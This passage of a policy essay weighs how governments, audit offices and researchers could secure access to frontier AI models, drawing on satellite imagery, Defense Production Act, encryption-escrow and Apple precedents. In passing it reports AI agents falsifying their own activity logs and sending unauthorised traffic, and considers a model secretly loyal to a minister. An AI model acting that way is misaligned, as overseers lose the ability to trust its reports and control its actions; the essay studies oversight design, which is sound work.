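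If the auditors have the same model, they can test this explanation. They run the 20,000 returns through it with the instructions the ministry says it used, and the model picks 210. The donors' finances therefore seem to account for only 10 of the 200 extra investigations, and something else for the other 190. Because models can give different answers to the same question, the auditors would repeat the test several times and compare the totals.

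The auditors need the exact version of the model that the ministry uses. If they used an older one, the ministry could reply that the older model was worse at spotting suspicious returns. Matching the ministry's access may still leave the auditors with far less access than the developer's staff. When the ministry uses a model on general sale, the audit office can buy the same one, so it needs a guarantee only once the executive gets models that nobody else can buy.

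With the same access, the auditors could also delete every mention of political donations from the files and see whether the model's choices changed. They could run the model on all of the ministry's case files instead of a small sample, or test whether it is as accurate as the minister has told the legislature.

The auditors would still not know where the 190 cases came from. The ministry might have given the model secret instructions or used a fine-tuned copy, or a minister might have handed an official a list of names. A model doesn't contain a record of how other people have used it, so the auditors need the ministry's logs. Those logs may be unreliable. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents in OpenAI's evaluations falsified their own activity logs, and proposes that a separate monitoring system should record what an agent did.

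Secret programmes are harder still to audit, because an audit office can't ask for the records of a programme it has never heard of. Rosenbacke and colleagues want military and intelligence bodies to record every consequential decision about frontier AI. The government could classify a record's contents but not its existence. The audit office would then at least know what to ask about, and legislators could withhold funding until they got an answer.

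Using the same model also means that if it is secretly loyal to the minister, the audit office's version will be too, and the audit could miss the problem. A model from another developer could help to expose this loyalty, but its choices would not be directly comparable with those of the ministry's model, so a serious audit would need both.

### Parity for outside researchers

In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo argues for giving safety researchers parity mainly because it would let them do more work. He expects outside groups to be able to spend billions of dollars on AI labour, and with the best models they would get more done for that money, whatever they worked on. He thinks parity might be worth more than a tenfold increase in these groups' staff. He also wants to push for parity soon, because current access is not far from it and early decisions may set a lasting precedent.

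The tenfold comparison depends on Nardo's forecast that insiders' advantage could grow from 2x to 60x. For now, the gain looks much smaller. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If so, doubling the number of outside researchers might make up for having no AI, provided the new researchers were as good as the existing ones and could work in parallel.

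A commenter on the post argues for sharing access even if the gap stays modest, because most good safety work will probably take place outside the leading company when it matters most. A researcher who joins OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind can't be sure that company will be ahead by then, and the leading company may have restricted its best model to a small group of its own staff.

Nardo lists many possible recipients, including evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers, academic laboratories and groups working on cyber or biological defence. He says three to five organisations might provide most of the benefit. He lists CAISI and UK AISI as a "maybe". He thinks it might be good for governments to have the best internal models, though he worries about them getting much better access than the public. He also thinks giving the public similar access to insiders would help with concentrations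 of power.

A guarantee for the executive alone would create the inequality that worries him. Parity for researchers would correct only part of it, since ordinary citizens would still be limited to the public model. But researchers who were free to publish could tell citizens what the government's models can do.

Evaluators may not feel free to speak openly while their access depends on a company's goodwill. In the replies to Nardo's post, people disagreed about whether an evaluator should disclose that it has special access. One argument for silence was that other groups would pester the company for the same favour. Others thought this absurd, because companies can easily ignore such requests and the public needs to know whether evaluators are getting what they need. A legal right of access would largely remove the reason for silence.

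*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic, and adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has since publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, so these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because Anthropic was able to drop a planned part of METR's autumn assessment.

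Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Such a law could stop a company from dismissing its evaluators. However, it would be designed to check developers and would not help an audit office check a ministry.

### Balancing public, private and civic power

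*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides society into four actors: the people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems, the "digital gorilla" of the title. It counts these systems as an actor because of their effects on society, without claiming that they are conscious or have rights. It then maps five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people believe), authoritative and physical. It proposes spreading authority over AI among many centres, with checks and balances between all four actors.

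On such a map, guaranteed access for the executive moves power from enterprises to the state and leaves the people's power unchanged. Access for researchers and civic groups would give the people some of the epistemic power. But treating the state as a single actor hides the important difference between a minister and the legislature's auditor. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies. Sharing access has a similar limit, because a legislature that obeys the president won't check him, however good its models are.

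*Who Can Say No?* is more useful on what someone with access can do with what they find. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires somebody who can notice that something has gone badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo the damage, and who would face consequences for doing nothing. Access to a model helps mostly with noticing problems, and even that takes time. OpenAI's engineers had full access and noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

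The paper asks every developer, funder, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can refuse a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A satisfactory answer has to include a named person, a date and a number that others can measure. It also has to include a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has done either.

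Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to have a supervisor with more power than Anthropic has given its evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares those evaluators to the officials regulators place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank does not pay its supervisor directly or decide whether to keep one, and that the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. Their proposed AI supervisor would draw on a pooled fund and could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a test environment.

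Some of this would carry over to an audit office. The office should have its own budget and a head whom ministers cannot dismiss. A separate body, which could be a court or the legislature through its control of spending, must have the power to suspend a ministry's system when the auditors find abuse. The paper's fifty historical precedents, from Roman tribunes to bank supervision, make such arrangements look familiar, but its authors say these are illustrations, not proof that the design would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them a stake in its conclusions.

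### Misuse and theft

The main objection to sharing access is that each new holder could misuse a model or have it stolen. This objection is serious because sharing reduces some dangers and increases others. Extra holders make a coup harder, since a coup depends on having better AI than one's opponents. But they also make it more likely that someone will release a deadly virus, which one malicious user among a thousand could do without having better AI than anyone else.

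For that reason, not every holder should get every capability. Auditors reading tax files don't need help with viruses or hacking, so they could use a model as strong as the ministry's with the safeguards in those areas left on. Companies already make some distinctions of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic both run schemes that let organisations apply for looser cyber safeguards, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions to evaluate before release. A commenter on Nardo's post could not recall a similar scheme for research on AI itself.

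The risk of sharing access also depends on how many outsiders get it. The commenter who expects most safety work to happen elsewhere thinks companies could admit, say, one outsider for every five staff with access without much extra risk. If 5,000 employees could use a model, 1,000 outsiders would increase the number of possible wrongdoers by 20%, assuming they were as trustworthy as the employees. An audit team of 50 would add 1%. The same commenter expects companies to rely less on trusting their own employees over time, and the protections they build to do so would make it easier to let outsiders in.

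This reply is weakest in the situation that worries Forethought most. If a company has restricted its best model to 50 people, adding 1,000 outsiders multiplies the number of users by 21. Sharing would then have to start with a few institutions, and safety would depend more on controls than on having few users.

Theft is easier to limit if the people newly given access use the model on the developer's machines instead of keeping their own copies. Someone could still steal an account, as happened with METR's key for public models, but the developer can close the account once it notices. However, a developer could also cut off an auditor who was investigating it, unless the law forbade this.

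Vetting raises a similar problem, because if the executive decides who is trustworthy, it can keep out the people who are supposed to check it. Some people who replied to Nardo thought researchers might now need the government's approval for special access. The legislature and the courts could vet their own staff to a common standard, and anyone rejected could appeal.

Logs of what each holder of access asks a model to do would help catch misuse, but they would also reveal what an auditor was investigating. A company or ministry that could read them would know which documents to alter or hide. An independent body could keep the logs sealed and open them only when there was evidence of abuse. Automatic filters could still block the most dangerous requests immediately, without showing anyone the rest of the auditor's work.

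## Can a guarantee be made to hold? Contracts, law and satellite imagery

A guarantee of access, whether for an agency or an auditor, has to prevent the developer from withdrawing that access. The US government could try to do this through its purchasing rules, a contract, a licence, an order under the Defense Production Act or a new law. It has used several of these tools with commercial satellite imagery for more than thirty years.

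| Route | What it could deliver | Does it reach a model the company doesn't sell? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement criterion | Faster delivery of models already on sale | No |
| Priority contract | Reserved capacity, successor models, notice before the service ends | Only if the developer agrees |
| Licence condition | Access in return for permission to operate | It could, but Congress would first have to create the licence |
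| Defense Production Act priority order | A place at the front of the queue | Probably not |
| New statute | Whatever Congress chooses, within the Constitution | Yes |

A procurement criterion is the weakest of these because a company that ignores it loses only the sale. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models also runs from public release, so it doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. The target may still affect what companies build. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that some may have to consider separate products for military and other customers.

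In a priority contract, the developer agrees to serve the government first or to set capacity aside for it. Governments already buy satellite images this way. *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026), from the American satellite company Planet Labs, describes a contract that gives German civil authorities exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity, along with a data platform hosted in Europe. An AI developer could similarly reserve chips for government work and promise several months' notice before ending the service. The contract could also cover internal models and their successors, though a developer has the most reason to exclude its best internal models.

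A signed contract can also fail to protect access. If the developer breaks it, a court will usually award money, which is little help to an agency that has lost its model during a cyberattack. It may not even be clear who cut the service. In October 2026 three members of Congress asked the White House to find out who had limited Ukraine's use of Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for governments, and whether the limits breached federal contracts, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Immediate Probe of Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026).

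A licence condition would be firmer, since a company that refused to comply could lose its right to operate. But AI developers don't need a federal licence to train or run a model, and Executive Order 14409 bars the use of its framework to create a licensing requirement.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) then explained that Title I contains two different powers.

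The well-established power puts government orders at the front of the queue. Suppose a developer can handle 100 requests a second and receives 150, 10 of them from agencies. With a priority order, the developer handles those 10 first, and the other 140 compete for the remaining 90 places. This would help agencies when chips are scarce, but they would still use the same model as everyone else.

The other power goes much further. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so there is little case law on its limits.

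For an internal model, the main obstacle is a Commerce Department regulation that lets companies reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who notes that some agencies think they can make companies accept orders for products the companies don't normally make. Baker argues that if Congress had meant this, it should have said so clearly. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

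A developer could therefore argue that it supplies its internal model to nobody. The government's best answer is probably that staff already use the model every day, so the order would only make the company share an existing product. Such an order would be easier to defend than one to retrain a model, which Rozenshtein thinks looks much more like a demand for a new product. But an internal model may lack the software and support that customers need, and the more of this the company had to build, the weaker the government's answer would be.

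Even a strong legal case might not secure access in time. Refusing an order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to block the order, which a court can sometimes do within days.

The original Act allowed the president to requisition property, a power better suited to internal models because it might have covered a copy of the weights. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act has been more useful for getting information. The Biden administration used it to make developers report their safety tests, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. That requirement, since rescinded, rested on the Act's information-gathering power in Title VII and did not let any agency use a model.

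The Act also needs regular renewal. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, including agencies' authority to give defence orders priority, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a five-year extension, but that the Senate still had no matching bill by mid-August.

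The House bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour, and the limit would partly address this. But it would also make the Act a poor basis for guaranteed parity, because agencies would want parity in ordinary times, when they can find and fix weaknesses before an attack.

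### Trade secrets and free speech

Only a new statute, then, could clearly let the government use internal models against a developer's wishes. Congress has been considering milder measures. The FRONTIER Act proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In June a House committee advanced a separate bill to establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Both bills are more about overseeing AI companies than using their models.

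A law that went further would have to respect the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property. The Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. It objected when the agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' applications.

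The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the government had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency might use companies' data. A company that applied for a registration after that had accepted those terms, and the agency owed it nothing for using the data as the law described.

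By this reasoning, a developer that trained a model before Congress created a right of access would have a stronger claim than one that trained its model afterwards. But advance notice might not be enough to defeat the later developer's claim. Monsanto received permission to sell a regulated pesticide in return for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell goods as a benefit for which the government can demand property. Congress could therefore struggle to defend a law that made companies hand over their weights without payment as a condition of selling AI.

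The form of access also affects how much the government would owe. If the government pays to use a model on the developer's own machines, the company loses little, but a leaked copy of the weights could cost it a lot. Suppose a developer expects its lead over competitors to earn $10 billion a year, and a leak from a government copy ends that lead six months early. The loss would be about $5 billion, and the company would surely try to recover it from the government.

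But takings law would not necessarily stop the government. In *Monsanto*, the Court declined to block the programme because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by setting a fair price for access in the statute.

The free-speech objection depends on what the government asks the developer to change. Rozenshtein points out that if training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove its guardrails could force a company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some selection of content by algorithms is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. A right to use an internal model as it stands should be easier to defend, since the developer would not have to retrain it. Agencies would still face any refusals trained into the model, however,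 and some military and cyber work needs a version without them.

### Licences and shutter control

Since the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, an American company has needed a federal licence to operate a private imaging satellite. In 1994 President Clinton issued a directive that let companies sell detailed images abroad under certain conditions. When national security, international obligations or foreign policy were at stake, the government could order a company to limit what it photographed or sold, a power known as shutter control. At such times the company also had to transmit its data in a form the government could use. The government could therefore use the licence to obtain images for itself and keep them from others.

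*Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, explains that shutter control largely avoids First Amendment challenges because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a news publisher. But the government has never formally invoked shutter control. Officials have preferred to buy images or ask companies to withhold them.

The best-known purchase came in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan. Only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country in high resolution, and the Pentagon bought all its available capacity there. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, puts the price at more than $1.9 million.

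The government already had spy satellites, so it probably valued keeping the pictures from others at least as much as having them. Observers called the deal "checkbook shutter control". The deal had much the same effect as a formal order, but the company was paid and had no reason to go to court.

### The largest customer

Large purchases then became routine. In 2010 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images for the US military and intelligence services, signed contracts with GeoEye and DigitalGlobe. The contracts, part of a programme called EnhancedView, were worth up to $7.3 billion over ten years. The money helped the companies build better satellites, and in return the agency got a reliable supply of images.

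The guarantee worked better for the government than for the companies, because the agency could decide each year whether to continue. In 2012, with its budget under pressure, the agency declined to commit to another full year of GeoEye's main imagery contract. GeoEye, which earned most of its revenue from the US government, agreed that July to merge with DigitalGlobe, and the merger was complete by February 2013.

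The government still had its images but could no longer choose between two American suppliers of the most detailed ones. An AI agency that relied on several developers could make the same mistake if it encouraged them to build expensive capacity for government work and then cut the budget. The government's next large contracts, in 2022, spread the work among Planet, BlackSky and Maxar, which had absorbed DigitalGlobe and is now called Vantor.

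Meanwhile, foreign competitors were making American restrictions less useful. New licensing rules in 2020 put lighter controls on satellites if similar images were widely available elsewhere. Under the rules, any restriction should also cover the "smallest area" and last "for the shortest period necessary".

Access that depends on another government's contract can be insecure. In March 2025 President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, and the United States temporarily cut off the country's access to unclassified Maxar images that the US government had bought. Ukraine had been using the images under an American contract and had none of its own to enforce. CJR reports that Vantor and similar companies then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own space capabilities. Countries that use American AI models through an agreement with Washington would be in much the same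 position as Ukraine.

### Images of the Iran war

The largest test began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. News organisations used commercial images, many from Planet, to report damage to American bases and to show that the United States had probably hit an elementary school. On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the region by four days. The following week it lengthened the delay to two weeks and expanded the area to include all of Iran. The delay applied to commercial access, and Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* concluded that civilian and military customers did not have equal priority.

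In April the delay became indefinite. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Planet was withholding images going back to 9 March and expected to do so until the war ended, with exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. Vantor said nobody had contacted it, but it was already limiting who could buy images of places where American and allied forces were operating.

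Planet eased its restrictions on archived images in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but access did not return to normal. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that limits covered much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces were not officially stationed.

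The stated reason was to stop Iran from using the images to find targets. That is a reasonable concern, but CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company, and Iran had other sources. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite images. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay would deal with the targeting problem, but he was not sure an indefinite delay was justified. He suspected that officials were embarrassed by what the images had revealed.

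The restrictions didn't keep the damage secret either. Iranian media published satellite pictures of American bases, and the Washington Post checked 109 of them against images from Copernicus, a European public programme. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) notes that the newspaper documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. With recent Planet images, the reporters could have been more precise and more certain that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

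### Why the companies agreed

Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to monitor conflicts, says that pressure from the American government to comply with these requests carries weight with companies "because the American government is their biggest customer" (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*). Defence and intelligence is also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, and grew by more than 50% last year, according to CJR.

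Money is probably not the whole explanation. Planet said it wanted to protect allied personnel and civilians, and its managers may well have meant it. The company also knew that officials could order what they were requesting. But the pattern since 2001 fits Ballinger's account fairly well. The state secured its images mainly by paying for a large share of them, and this also gave it enough influence to keep images from others without issuing an order.

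Congress may now make that influence more formal. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. A company that accepted government contracts could then face more control over its sales to other customers.

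### Would the same approach work for AI?

The government is a much less important customer for AI developers. Before OpenAI's latest offer, public employees held about a million ChatGPT licences, which would bring in $180 million a year at the old fee of $15 a month. That would be less than 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue, which was about $13 billion in 2025 and has grown since. If all 23 million eligible employees paid the fee, they would bring in $4.1 billion a year, which would give the government real influence. But OpenAI has cut the fee to zero and hopes to earn money from usage.

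Military spending adds little to the government's leverage over AI developers. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. Even if OpenAI received the full amount in one year, it would equal only about 1.5% of its 2025 revenue. Unlike GeoEye, which could not survive for long as an independent company without the government's money, a leading AI developer could do without it. The government would have to spend many times more on AI before it could expect the treatment it gets from satellite companies.

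Buying exclusive use of a popular AI model would also cost far more than buying up Ikonos. The Pentagon needed only one satellite's time over one country, but for a model it would have to replace the revenue from all the developer's other customers. A deal to share an internal model only with the government might be cheaper, since such a model has no outside customers, but no one else would have access to it.

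The missing licence also matters, because the requests Planet received were backed by an enforceable power, and officials have no comparable power to obtain an AI developer's internal model. They do have strong powers to restrict AI models, as the commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic showed in June, and a company might share an internal model to avoid such restrictions. But such access would depend on who was in office and how willing they were to make threats, so it would be a weak guarantee.

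A well-written contract is probably enough to guarantee parity with the public or with trusted partners, since developers want to sell those services anyway. A contract for access to internal models works only while the developer is willing, and a company that values its lead more than the government's money will refuse. Congress would then have to pass a statute and compensate the developer for what the government takes.

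A statute should also restrict what the government can ask for. The 2020 satellite rules required any limits to be small and short, but in 2026 a voluntary request from officials led to a blackout that covered whole countries for months. A law on AI access would need to cover informal requests as well as formal orders, for example by making agencies publish any request that a developer withhold a model from other customers.

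## Does special access for the state weaken security? The record in cryptography

A law that let agencies use internal models would also give thieves another way to reach those models. Governments have faced a similar problem in cryptography, where for more than thirty years they have looked for ways to read encrypted messages without creating a weakness that others could exploit.

### How the agencies lost their lead

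Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies did most of the advanced work on codes. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleagues found practical methods by 1974, but GCHQ kept them secret until 1997. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in 1976, and others built on it the next year. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea and two to four years ahead on the methods.

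Unlike in AI, where it is behind a few companies, the state started ahead of the public in cryptography. But once outsiders could make good codes, agencies needed companies' help to read them. The US government had some leverage because the law classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could sell it at home but needed a State Department licence to export it.

### The Clipper chip

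In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Matt Blaze, who worked at the company's Bell Laboratories, recounts this in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use the alternative, and the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

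The government announced the chip inside them, called Clipper, in April 1993. Companies could freely export products containing it, because investigators would be able to decrypt the calls. The method was key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key:

1. Each chip had a serial number and a secret unit key. Two escrow agencies each held one share of the unit key, and neither share was any use without the other.
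2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which they used to encrypt the conversation.
3. The chip sent a 128-bit access field along with the call. It contained the 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all the chips.
4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was valid.
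5. Investigators who had recorded a call used the family key to read the serial number, which they gave to both agencies. They combined the two shares into the unit key, recovered the session key and decrypted the conversation.

Blaze found a weakness in the fourth step. The receiving chip didn't have the caller's unit key, so it could not verify that the encrypted session key in the field was genuine. It could only test the checksum, a short number calculated from other data so that a receiver can detect errors or tampering. The checksum was 16 bits long, so it had only 65,536 possible values.

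A caller could therefore try random access fields on a chip until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average. The other device would accept the call, and the NSA's cipher would fully protect the conversation. But investigators would find a meaningless serial number in the field and could not recover the session key. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled the number of attempts needed, so a 32-bit checksum would have required about 4.3 billion.

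After a draft of Blaze's *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) reached the press, NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its basic objective of securing communication while allowing lawful wiretaps, and that use of the system was voluntary. Voluntary use was also a weakness, because criminals who worried about wiretaps could buy something else. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the system, and the government had abandoned Clipper by 1998.

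Blaze's method let users block the state's access while keeping their calls encrypted. It did not let outsiders listen in. The escrow agencies' database of keys would have been the main target for foreign spies, but so few people used the system that probably no one seriously tried to attack the database. Clipper is therefore better evidence that guaranteed access is hard to enforce than that outsiders can exploit it.

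A law requiring an AI developer to give agencies the same model its staff use would face the same enforcement problem. If officials checked only a few test scores, the developer could supply a weaker model tuned to match those scores, much as a false access field could pass Clipper's checksum. Officials would need inspectors who could compare the two models inside the company.

### Wiretaps and Salt Typhoon

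In 1994, the United States passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires communications companies to build their systems so that law enforcement can intercept a target's communications. Chinese state-backed hackers known as Salt Typhoon may have spent months inside the systems that handle these wiretaps, according to Nextgov/FCW's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024).

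In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. CALEA systems also handle some orders for surveillance of foreign agents, so China could use a list of targets to learn which of its spies the United States had found.

People disagree about whether CALEA let the hackers in. *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024), by the privacy group EPIC, says it is widely believed that the law's requirements made the attack possible. In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but had not necessarily entered through them, and that at two of the companies they had explored other parts of the network first. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt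 Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) notes that the hackers' methods were not public.

The networks had many other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a 2022 report commissioned by CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecommunications. The hackers later breached at least nine large US providers. They used one weakness named in the report for early reconnaissance, although two former officials said it was not how the hackers got in.

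On this evidence, the wiretap systems were a valuable target inside poorly defended networks, though the intruders may not have entered through them. The systems still harmed security by keeping highly sensitive government requests where an intruder could find them. An AI service for agencies could do the same. If the NSA asked an internal model to look for flaws in military software, the record of questions and answers would list flaws that nobody had fixed yet, and a foreign spy might want that record as much as the model itself.

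### Britain's demand to Apple

Fifteen cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze and Diffie, set out the general case against this kind of access in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They had three main objections. Access would force companies to keep keys that well-designed systems now delete after use. It would make systems more complicated, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. And anyone who held the keys would become a target for attackers.

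A dispute between the British government and Apple has since tested such access in practice. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a secret "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025, news emerged that Apple had received a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data only on the user's own devices, so Apple can't decrypt that data, even for a court.

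Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that month. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that this appears to have been the company's way of complying. With iCloud's standard protection, Apple holds the encryption keys in its data centres, so it can respond to lawful requests. But someone who broke in might be able to use the keys too. British users therefore lost some protection from thieves as well as from the police, although there is no public sign that anyone has stolen data this way.

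The demand also caused trouble with the United States. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says the new order was believed to cover only British users.

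Apple's first legal claim was dismissed after circumstances changed, and the company brought another in July 2026, according to the tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's argument that even confirming this would damage national security. Schneier (2026) commented in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* that "we all kind of knew this". The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, new British users still could not turn the feature on. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had not set a deadline.

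The government says that the notice only requires Apple to maintain help it has given for years, and that officials never have direct access to a company's systems. It also says that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but it doesn't address the technical objection that a company able to decrypt data for the police can also lose control of the keys.

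Secrecy made the order harder for legislators to examine. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress. A secret order for access to an AI model could likewise keep legislators from learning the details.

### What carries over to AI

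An escrowed key decrypts other people's data, so everyone who uses the product bears some of the risk, whereas access to a model gives officials a tool. If an agency starts using an internal OpenAI model, that does not make it easier for strangers to read ordinary customers' conversations. The strongest argument against key escrow is that it weakens protection for the whole public, and this mostly does not apply to government access to AI models.

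Government access to AI models, like government access to encryption keys, gives thieves a second point of entry. A thief who cannot steal from the company may be able to steal from the government instead. The theft of model weights would also be permanent, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. A company can at least replace a stolen key, although this won't protect messages the thief has already read.

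A closer precedent is the theft of the NSA's hacking tools. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published several of them, and a month later the WannaCry attack used one to spread around the world, disrupting British hospitals. The NSA had built the tools for its own use but failed to keep them secret. An internal model that can find the software flaws such tools exploit, without human help, would be far more useful to a thief.

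### Three ways to give the government access

The security risk of a second point of entry depends on what someone could reach through it. A government could use a model through the developer's service, in a secure room at the developer's site, or by running its own copy of the weights.

| | Service run by the developer | Secure room at the developer's site | Copy in a government facility |
|---|---|---|---|
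| Who could steal the model | Someone who breaches the developer. A stolen government account allows use, and some copying of abilities | Someone who breaches the developer, or a dishonest visitor or employee with access to the room's machines | Someone who breaches either the developer or the facility, including insiders at both |
| Who can switch it off | The developer | The developer, which controls the building and the power | The government |
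| Who can see the government's queries | The developer, unless technical controls prevent it | Whoever runs the room's machines and logs, which could be the government | The government |

If agencies use a model as a service, the weights stay with the developer, which can close a stolen account. Until it does, the thief can train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and FBI have accused China-based companies of distilling American models. Agencies with access to a developer's internal model would have to protect their accounts especially well, since a thief could not buy the same answers elsewhere.

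A developer can look for distillation by watching for unusual patterns of requests. But an intelligence agency won't want a company to read its questions, and hiding them makes it easier for a thief using the agency's account to go unnoticed. As a compromise, the developer could see how many requests each account makes, while the agency's own security staff check their content.

A secure room would suit work that is sensitive but fairly small in scale. Its machines could run without a connection to the internet or the developer's other systems, and officials could keep the logs. There are precedents for working on a supplier's premises. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI developers, and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories. METR's team at Anthropic is another example.

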